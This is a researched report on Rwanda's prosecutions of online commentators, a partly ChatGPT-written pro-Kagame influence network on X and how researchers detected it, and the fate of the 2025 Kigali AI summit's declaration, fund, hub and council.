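In June 2024 a Rwandan court sentenced the YouTube commentator Abdallah Bicahaga to 15 years in prison for genocide denial. He had fled the country, so the court tried him in his absence. His wife received ten years on charges including complicity in genocide denial, trivialising the genocide and complicity in inciting public unrest. According to Freedom House, Bicahaga had often shared controversial narratives about the RPF's role in the genocide. In October 2024 another YouTube commentator, Abdoul Rachid Hakuzimana, received seven years for genocide denial, inciting division and spreading false information.

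The government justifies such laws by pointing to the role of speech in the 1994 genocide. A radio station, RTLM, called on its listeners to murder Tutsi, and the UN's tribunal for Rwanda later found that it had been a key instrument of the genocide. Ugirashebuja told the UN that Rwanda had expanded its media while taking care to prevent hate speech and safeguard national unity. *Rwanda's Online Militants* (Mwasa, 2025) makes the case at more length, describing deniers who call the massacres a by-product of civil war, claim there was a "double genocide" of Hutu and Tutsi, or dispute the death toll. It puts the daily audience for hostile propaganda of all kinds at more than 300,000 but gives no method for the figure.

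This is a serious argument, and Germany and several other European countries punish Holocaust denial for similar reasons. Critics mostly accept the history but object to how far the laws reach. Louis Gitinywa, a Rwandan lawyer who has handled free-expression cases, told the Reuters Institute that the government uses the context of 1994 as a "double-edged sword" against attempts to hold the state accountable. Some of the offences have little to do with genocide. The penal code punishes false information said to damage Rwanda's international standing, and the cybercrime law allows prison sentences of up to five years for publishing "rumours" online or damaging a person's credibility.

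Two cases from 2026 support the critics. Aimable Karasira, an academic and YouTuber, had spoken publicly about losing relatives both to the perpetrators of the genocide and to the RPF in 1994. Police arrested him in 2021, and a court convicted him on charges that included "divisionism". He died in May 2026, on the day he was due to leave prison. Human Rights Watch's *Two More Journalists Arrested in Rwanda* (2026) calls the circumstances questionable, and Progressive International goes further, saying he was killed. His prosecution shows how the law can blur the distinction between denying the genocide and making the factual claim that RPF soldiers also killed civilians.

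The other case, which does not involve the genocide, began in May 2026, when the authorities detained Augustin Nsanzimana and Emmanuel Niyonshuti, who worked for the YouTube channel Imbarutso ya Demokarasi. The channel had published a video alleging deaths in an unofficial detention centre in Kigali, and prosecutors accused the two men of publishing "rumors that may incite fear". Their lawyers said they had no access to counsel for the first six days. On 2 June a judge confirmed their pre-trial detention. The video's claims may be wrong, but they concern how the state treats detainees, and the memory of RTLM cannot justify jailing journalists for reporting on that.

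### The pro-Kagame network on X

The evidence closest to AI comes from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which studies online influence operations. Wack, Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Old Despots, New Tricks*, identified 464 accounts on X that had posted more than 650,000 messages since January 2024. The researchers noticed them in late May, when a wave of posts attacked *Rwanda Classified*, a set of reports by Forbidden Stories and partner newsrooms whose subjects included the suspicious death of the journalist John Williams Ntwali. Hervada (2025), in *Rwanda Classified*, reports that the 464 accounts produced 44 percent of all tweets with the hashtag #RwandaClassified in the days after the reports came out.

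Influence networks used to give themselves away by pasting the same text into many accounts, which platforms can detect automatically. A language model gets around this by wording the same message differently each time. The Clemson researchers caught the network anyway, from several signs:

- Posts from different accounts had almost the same structure, one or two sentences followed by a hashtag.
- Hundreds of posts on a subject gave the same information in slightly different words.
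- Some accounts published the instructions they had given ChatGPT, or the opening of its answer. One post began with an offer of 50 content ideas for thanking the RPF, as Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024) reports.

The leaked instructions are the best evidence, since a person can write repetitively but has no reason to type a chatbot's preamble. They prove that ChatGPT wrote some of the posts, but not that it wrote all 650,000, which is the total for everything the accounts posted. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, investigated after the Clemson study and banned a set of accounts that originated in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) put the output the company had identified at thousands of tweets or more, so the machine-written share of the 650,000 posts remains unknown.

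Just over half of the network's messages defended Rwanda's position on the war in eastern Congo. Others shifted attention from Rwanda's critics to the football clubs the country sponsors. Before the July 2024 election, several accounts began promoting Kagame's candidacy. The network also spread doctored pictures, including one that put the face of the opposition leader Victoire Ingabire on a militia fighter with a machine gun.

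### Who ran it

The Clemson researchers did not say who ran the campaign. The Media Forensics Hub calls it "RPF-aligned", which describes whom it served. Morgan Wack, the study's first author, wrote in an article that allAfrica (2024) carried that the small variations AI can produce make attribution harder. OpenAI linked the activity only to "individuals in Rwanda". VOA (2024), the American broadcaster, reported that Kagame's government had launched the campaign, which the researchers had not established.

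Most posts went out in normal working hours, with fewer at weekends, so the people behind them were probably posting as their job or while at work. This pattern would fit a ministry, a party office or a public relations firm equally well. Samuel Baker Byansi, an exiled journalist who worked on *Rwanda Classified*, told the Reuters Institute that the government maintains a "Social Media Brigade" of paid trolls, bloggers and influencers. He says he saw how it was organised when the intelligence services tried to recruit him. His account is first-hand, but he is a single witness and a target of the attacks. The use of contractors also has a precedent. The Guardian linked an online smear campaign against the British author Michela Wrong, a critic of Kagame, to employees of Chelgate, a reputation management firm in the UK.

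Mwasa disagrees, arguing that online support for Rwanda is spontaneous and that the claim of secret payments is unfounded. The article profiles young Rwandans who post under their own names and faces. There is no reason to doubt that many of them are sincere, but their sincerity does not rule out a network of fake accounts as well. The article does not discuss the leaked ChatGPT text or explain accounts like Amahoro66, which posted 40 tweets on Congo in 11 minutes in February 2025 and whose profile picture Hervada traced to an altered photograph of an Algerian actress.

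The best-supported conclusion is that people in Rwanda ran an organised, partly automated campaign for Kagame and his party. It is plausible but unproven that the state directed it. This limits the criticism that the study can support. Kagame benefited from the propaganda, but no published evidence shows that he ordered it or knew how it was made.

The network's effect on readers was probably small. OpenAI found that none of the posts it identified drew more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, though some of the network's hashtags at times reached the top ten on X in Rwanda. Kagame was in no danger of losing the election either. Wack told Hervada that the network seemed to be trying to discredit the *Rwanda Classified* investigation and make relevant information harder to find. Posts with little engagement can still make information harder to find if they make up 44 percent of what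 appears under a hashtag.

### The attacks on Belgium and later reporting

Despite the bans, accounts from the network were posting about Congo again by February 2025. One of them, Ndagije_sam, posted images, made with X's own AI tool, Grok, of the South African and Congolese presidents on piles of minerals.

In March 2025 Rwanda broke off diplomatic relations with Belgium, and Rwandan accounts on X began to harass Belgian officials. VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, investigated the accounts that month and described a Rwandan influence operation that used AI. Freedom House says the accounts showed signs of coordination and used strategies similar to those of the network from the 2024 election. The same people may have run both, but others could have copied the methods once the Clemson study was public. Freedom House gives Rwanda 1 out of 4 for manipulation of online information, but it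 draws on both investigations, so its score doesn't independently confirm either.

At the same time, false news reports in Rwanda claimed that Belgium had sent hundreds of troops to fight the M23 in Congo. Some mentioned tanks, which the Belgian army does not have. Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, blamed Rwanda and "actors sympathetic to the Rwandan cause", according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium condemns Rwandan fake news campaign about military deployment in Congo*. Prévot's government was in a dispute with Rwanda, but even he allowed that people outside the Rwandan state might also be involved. Belga's report does not mention AI.

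Reporting from 2026 adds more testimony than technical evidence. *Hybrid Repression*, also published in The Elephant, describes AI-made caricatures that declared journalists enemies of the state, but these examples come from the Clemson report of two years earlier. Its newer material is Byansi's account of how the authorities cultivated him. He says they offered him 500 dollars to become an informant, and that a police intelligence officer had the import tax on his car waived.

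### Rwanda's answers to the UN

In the Universal Periodic Review, UN member states review each other's human rights records and make recommendations. The state under review can "support" a recommendation or "note" it, which in practice means declining it. Rwanda's latest review took place on 21 January 2026. In the Government of Rwanda's *Rwanda's Statements during the Adoption of its Fourth-Cycle UPR Outcome* (2026), its ambassador in Geneva, Urujeni Bakuramutsa, reported that Rwanda had supported 249 of the 286 recommendations and noted the other 37.

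Rwanda supported 26 of 28 recommendations on press freedom and media development, according to allAfrica's *Media Freedom* (2026), which does not identify the two Rwanda declined. The ambassador's statement does not list the 37 recommendations either, or mention surveillance, so Rwanda's position on any recommendation about spying is unclear. She said the government notes recommendations that need further consideration at home, do not fully reflect the national context, or cover areas where effective remedies already exist.

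Rwanda has been jailing journalists and online commentators, and some of the requests concerned their freedom to work. The UK Government's *UPR51* statement asked Rwanda to use its review of media policy to let citizen journalists and online commentators work safely and freely. Norway's *Recommendations to Rwanda* (2026) asked the government to let journalists work without fear of reprisals.

Supporting 26 of 28 is a much larger share than in 2021, when by Human Rights Watch's count Rwanda supported 13 recommendations on free expression and access to information and noted another 13, though the two counts may not cover the same subjects. Human Rights Watch also says the government failed to implement the recommendations it had accepted. Ugirashebuja can point to at least one reform, the December 2023 repeal of provisions that made it a crime to insult foreign officials, but it did not help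 Rwandans who criticise their own officials. The two journalists from Imbarutso ya Demokarasi were in custody when the ambassador told the Human Rights Council that Rwanda had enhanced freedom of expression and reinforced press freedom.

In December 2026 a committee of Rwandan media bodies presented a plan for carrying out the press freedom recommendations. It proposes a legal defence fund, a record of violations against journalists, and advocacy for changes to the cybercrime law. Emmanuel Mugisha, executive secretary of the Rwanda Media Commission, which sits on the committee, said that the limits on free expression as now framed leave "room for abuse". His criticism is similar to that of foreign critics, but it comes from within Rwanda's own system of media regulation. The plan would also widen the legal definition of a journalist to include citizen journalists and social media influencers.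 This could give YouTubers the protection they lack or subject them to the accreditation rules, which the plan also proposes to review.

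## What became of the Kigali summit's pledges

Twenty months after the Kigali summit, the Africa AI Council exists and a Rwandan AI hub has a funder. But the $60 billion Africa AI Fund has no known money, and the Africa Declaration on AI, which announced the Fund, has no deadlines. Kagame has said he wants talks about AI to produce practical outcomes, so it is fair to judge his leadership partly by these results. The Declaration also shows what the organisers meant by AI governance.

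### The Africa Declaration

Ministers and officials signed the Declaration in Kigali on 4 April 2025. In *AI is not Africa's savior* (2025), a Brookings Institution article, the AI policy researcher Chinasa Okolo counted 49 of the African Union's 55 member states among the signatories. The full text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 states plus the African Union and Smart Africa, for a total of 54. *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa* (Omilana, 2025), published four days after the signing, also gives 54, so Okolo's count is probably too low. The member states missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. Tanzania's education minister was among the summit's listed speakers, so a state's absence from the list does not necessarily mean that it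 boycotted the summit.

According to Omilana, three organisations coordinated the drafting: Qhala, a Kenyan technology company; Smart Africa, whose board Kagame chairs; and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), which works under Rwanda's ICT ministry. The text is therefore better evidence of Kagame's agenda than most of his speeches, although 52 governments had to find it acceptable.

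The document has no ratification procedure, reporting requirement or penalty, and it assigns nobody to check whether governments comply, although the signatories write "we shall" throughout and close with the "in witness whereof" of a treaty. The more specific promises concern university curricula, shared datasets, regional data centres and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. Under the heading of governance, the signatories agree only to support responsible national policies, share knowledge and promote cooperation between governments.

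The pledges mention privacy twice. One guiding principle is that "Safeguards must be implemented to prevent harm and protect privacy", with priority for "human dignity, rights, freedoms" and the environment. The section on data promises privacy through technical standards such as encryption, in compliance with national data protection laws. These measures would help keep hackers out of a hospital database, but they don't limit what a government may do with data it already holds. The reference to national law also leaves each state to set its own standard.

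The Declaration does not use the words "surveillance" or "monitoring", or mention elections, censorship or the press. Rwanda could honour every specific commitment in it without changing how it authorises interceptions or prosecutes YouTubers. The omission is weak evidence about Kagame's motives, since many of the other signatories had their own reasons to avoid the subject and declarations of this kind tend to be vague. The organisers also listed as a speaker Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist and critic of surveillance technology known for exposing racial and gender bias in face recognition.

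### The Africa AI Fund

The Declaration's signatories wrote that a "$60 billion Africa AI Fund will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital. The sentence leaves out who will establish the fund and who will pay for it. The Declaration sets no national contributions and no date, so the $60 billion is a target. The New Times' *Rwanda to co-chair AI session at Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi* (May 2026) described the Declaration as "backed by a $60 billion pledge", which is misleading because nobody had pledged the money.

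There is no public record of a contribution to the fund from any government, development bank, company or foundation, so the best estimate of the amount committed since the summit is zero. Private negotiations may be under way, but the organisers of a fund trying to raise tens of billions would have every reason to announce its first contributor.

News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reported in January that the Fund remained "largely on paper", with no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable. The article wrongly counts the Democratic Republic of Congo as a signatory and treats the Council's membership as unsettled two months after Smart Africa had named the members, but no later announcement contradicts its account of the Fund. In May 2025, a Senegalese official had told reporters to expect nothing concrete before the next African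 Union summit because it was unclear how the Fund would be governed. A Moroccan official was more hopeful because the Fund had at least been costed.

The target was always ambitious. News Ghana notes that more than 20 African countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it, and that the continent already has an infrastructure funding gap of $68 billion to $100 billion a year. The money for a fund of this size would have to come mostly from outside investors, or from governments that are cutting their health and education budgets.

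Other institutions have since started or proposed their own funding schemes. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in February 2026, and in October their officials met in Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery", according to UNDP (2026). In November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another fund, of $10 billion, according to *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026). Both are separate from the Kigali fund, which suggests that people who know African development finance well are not waiting for it.

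### The Gates-funded hub

The hub is the smallest of the four pledges and the only one with a named donor. During the summit, the Gates Foundation and Rwanda's ICT ministry signed a memorandum of understanding to create the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which C4IR would host. The foundation pledged "up to $7.5 million" over three years, according to the press release reproduced in *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub* (Sugira, 2025). Such memoranda usually record an intention rather than an enforceable debt, and "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum.

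The foundation appears to have gone beyond the pledge. In October 2025 the junior ICT minister, Yves Iradukunda, told Rwandan senators that the funding had reached $17.5 million, as reported in The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). Even so, the sums are tiny beside the Fund's target:

| Sum | Amount | Fraction of the Fund's target |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | 1 |
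| AI funding raised by African startups over about two years | more than $200 million | about 1/300 |
| Hub funding by October 2025 | $17.5 million | about 1/3,400 |
| Hub funding as signed in April 2025 | up to $7.5 million | 1/8,000 |
| Known commitments to the Fund | none | 0 |

One of the hub's planned projects would let nurses with little training use AI-assisted ultrasound to estimate the age of a pregnancy and spot high-risk cases in under ten minutes. Another would forecast demand for medicines so that clinics run out less often, and a third would grade primary school pupils' answer sheets from photographs. Iradukunda expected the first applications to be running in 2026, but it is unclear whether they are.

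Some of these tools would handle medical records and symptoms, so Rwanda's 2021 data protection law is directly relevant. The tools have little to do with the surveillance that exiles and journalists complain about.

### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa announced the Council in February 2025 and planned to present its 15 members at the Kigali summit, according to TechAfrica News (2025). At the summit the signatories endorsed the Council, but it had no members until November, when Smart Africa's board formally established it.

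The Africa AI Council's members are seven ICT ministers, including Rwanda's Paula Ingabire, and eight people from outside government. *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a Smart Africa press release on allAfrica, lists five of the eight as coming from Google, Microsoft, Orange, the AI company InstaDeep and the Gates Foundation. The others are a data science professor, the head of a project on African languages and the editor of a Tunisian technology publication. Smart Africa, the African Union Commission and the ITU ran the selection and received more than 400 applications, some from civil society. They chose no one from an organisation that works mainly on human rights, although the signatories had promised that the Council would draw on civil society.

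The Council's mandate is to provide "strategic, actionable recommendations", but like the AI for Good Global Commission, it cannot make governments follow them. Its recommendations could still matter because many African states are writing their first AI laws and may copy whatever model they are offered. A recommendation on police use of face recognition would be good evidence that the Council takes digital rights seriously, but there is no sign of one so far.

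By December 2026 the Council had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an "AI Leaders Collective" of officials, researchers and business leaders to help these groups with specific questions. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no dates for the first projects and did not explain how participants would be chosen. The Council is therefore active, but its recent news is about new structures, not advice that a government has adopted. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* urged the Council to convene a temporary working group on AI safety and security, but none of the six has that as its stated subject.

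### The critics, and the war in Congo

Okolo spoke at the summit and called it a significant milestone, but she also criticized it. Her main complaint was "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems. She cited the claim that only AI could transform the region's most important sectors, made in a report handed out at a session whose sponsors included Google and Sand Technologies. Companies that hope to sell AI to African governments stand to gain from that claim. Her objection holds however capable AI becomes, because a clinic without electricity cannot run any model. She acknowledged that spending on power and internet connections for AI would be useful even if the AI boom ended.

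She was also sceptical about delivery, saying that earlier statements, such as the Bletchley and Hamburg declarations, had shown "limited transparency" about how signatories would carry them out and what became of the funding. Her criticism stops short of calling those declarations failures, and it fits the Africa AI Fund well.

Okolo's third point is that important funders were missing, particularly European and North American aid agencies, which she attributed to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo. She also saw few African Union staff, apart from the head of its commission and one commissioner. Her evidence is what she observed at the event, and no agency appears to have given the war as its reason. The Americans may have been absent because the US government was dismantling its aid agency, USAID, in the same months. But Rwanda had broken off relations with Belgium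 over the war less than three weeks before the summit, so some European reluctance would be unsurprising.

C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) lists speakers from three private philanthropies, the Gates Foundation, the Mastercard Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. Their presence may help explain why the hub raised money and the Fund did not, since a hub needs only one willing foundation, whereas a $60 billion fund needs governments and development banks. If Okolo is right, the war is the closest thing to documented harm that Kagame's record has done to his AI plans, and that harm comes from his foreign policy, not his treatment of critics online.

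CIPESA, the African digital policy group that has criticised Rwanda at the UN over surveillance, was friendlier about the summit, where it had helped to run side sessions. Its *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, published the same month, credited the summit with "important steps", among them the Declaration, the hub and the Council. It added that governments must now "stump up funds" for research, and that the continent had very little government-funded AI.

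The article does not mention surveillance or Rwanda's rights record, and neither does Okolo's. CIPESA evidently isn't afraid to raise the subject, so it probably saw the summit as a separate matter. The best-informed criticism of the summit is therefore about whether the pledges will be kept, and it would apply equally to a host with no record of rights abuses.

### The organisers' case

The organisers called the summit "a resounding success". Attendees from Partnership on AI, an outside non-profit, also praised it, writing in *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* that the Declaration helped to create "a shared commitment to specific objectives". A year on, Sugira's *One year later, Africa’s AI drive shifts toward execution* presented the effort as moving from promises to delivery.

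This argument has some merit. The hub's funding more than doubled within seven months, and the Council has been formed and has working groups. Continental institutions are slow, and twenty months is too short to expect a finished $60 billion fund. But it is reasonable to expect a first contributor, a manager or a timetable by then, and the organisers have announced none of these.

Okolo wrote in August 2025 that the organisers were preparing a second summit. It is unclear whether it took place, and no account of one seems to have been published. African governments have since discussed AI at other meetings, including one in Nairobi in May 2026 where Rwanda was due to co-chair an AI session.

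### Summit publicity in the United States

Rwanda also promoted the summit in the United States. Yorktown Solutions, a Washington lobbying firm, works for the Rwanda Development Board, the government's investment agency. On 6 April 2025, two days after the summit closed, the firm filed copies of C4IR's summit page and Sugira's article on the hub with the US Justice Department, as material it was distributing for the board. Yorktown Solutions' *Supplemental Statement* (2026) shows that the board was still a client in November 2025, and describes the work as attracting American investment and contacting companies, US agencies and the media.

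Such filings are routine, because American law requires agents of foreign clients to disclose this kind of material. The same firm also represents business groups from Serbia, Togo and Ukraine. The documents show that Rwanda used the summit to advertise itself to Americans, which lends some support to the complaint that Kagame's AI role improves his government's image. But there is no evidence in them that the publicity changed anyone's mind about Rwanda, and most governments that host a large conference would try to use it for publicity.

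### Rwanda's own AI policy and agency

Kagame's government has more control over AI at home than over a continental fund. Rwanda's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy for the Republic of Rwanda* (2023) aims to make the country a leading African centre for AI while reducing the risks, which it says "require ethical principles and precautions". Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, lists five such principles in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), an opinion article from The New Times. They are doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", meaning that people can understand how a system works. He estimates that about 70 percent of the policy concerns skills, and he defends that emphasis, arguing that regulators have to understand AI before they can police it. He also notes that the principles are not legal duties.

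In June 2026 the cabinet approved a National AI Agency, the country's first institution devoted entirely to AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). Its task is to coordinate AI development, adoption, investment and governance. Mugisha thinks its mandate leans towards promotion and that its power to enforce compliance is unclear.

Neither step appears to restrain the police or the intelligence services. The policy could not do so even if it were meant to cover them, because nobody can enforce its principles in court. The agency's responsibility for "governance" is broad enough to include police use of AI, but no public description of the agency gives it authority over the security services. Even with that authority, the agency would need unusual independence to use it, because it answers to the same government as those services.

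Mugisha wants a binding AI Act, modelled partly on the European Union's, that would place duties on users as well as builders of AI systems such as humanoid robots and self-driving cars. If the act treated the police as users, it could also cover camera networks and face recognition. Copying the European law would still leave a large gap, because it exempts systems used exclusively for national security, which is how a government would be most likely to justify spying on its critics.
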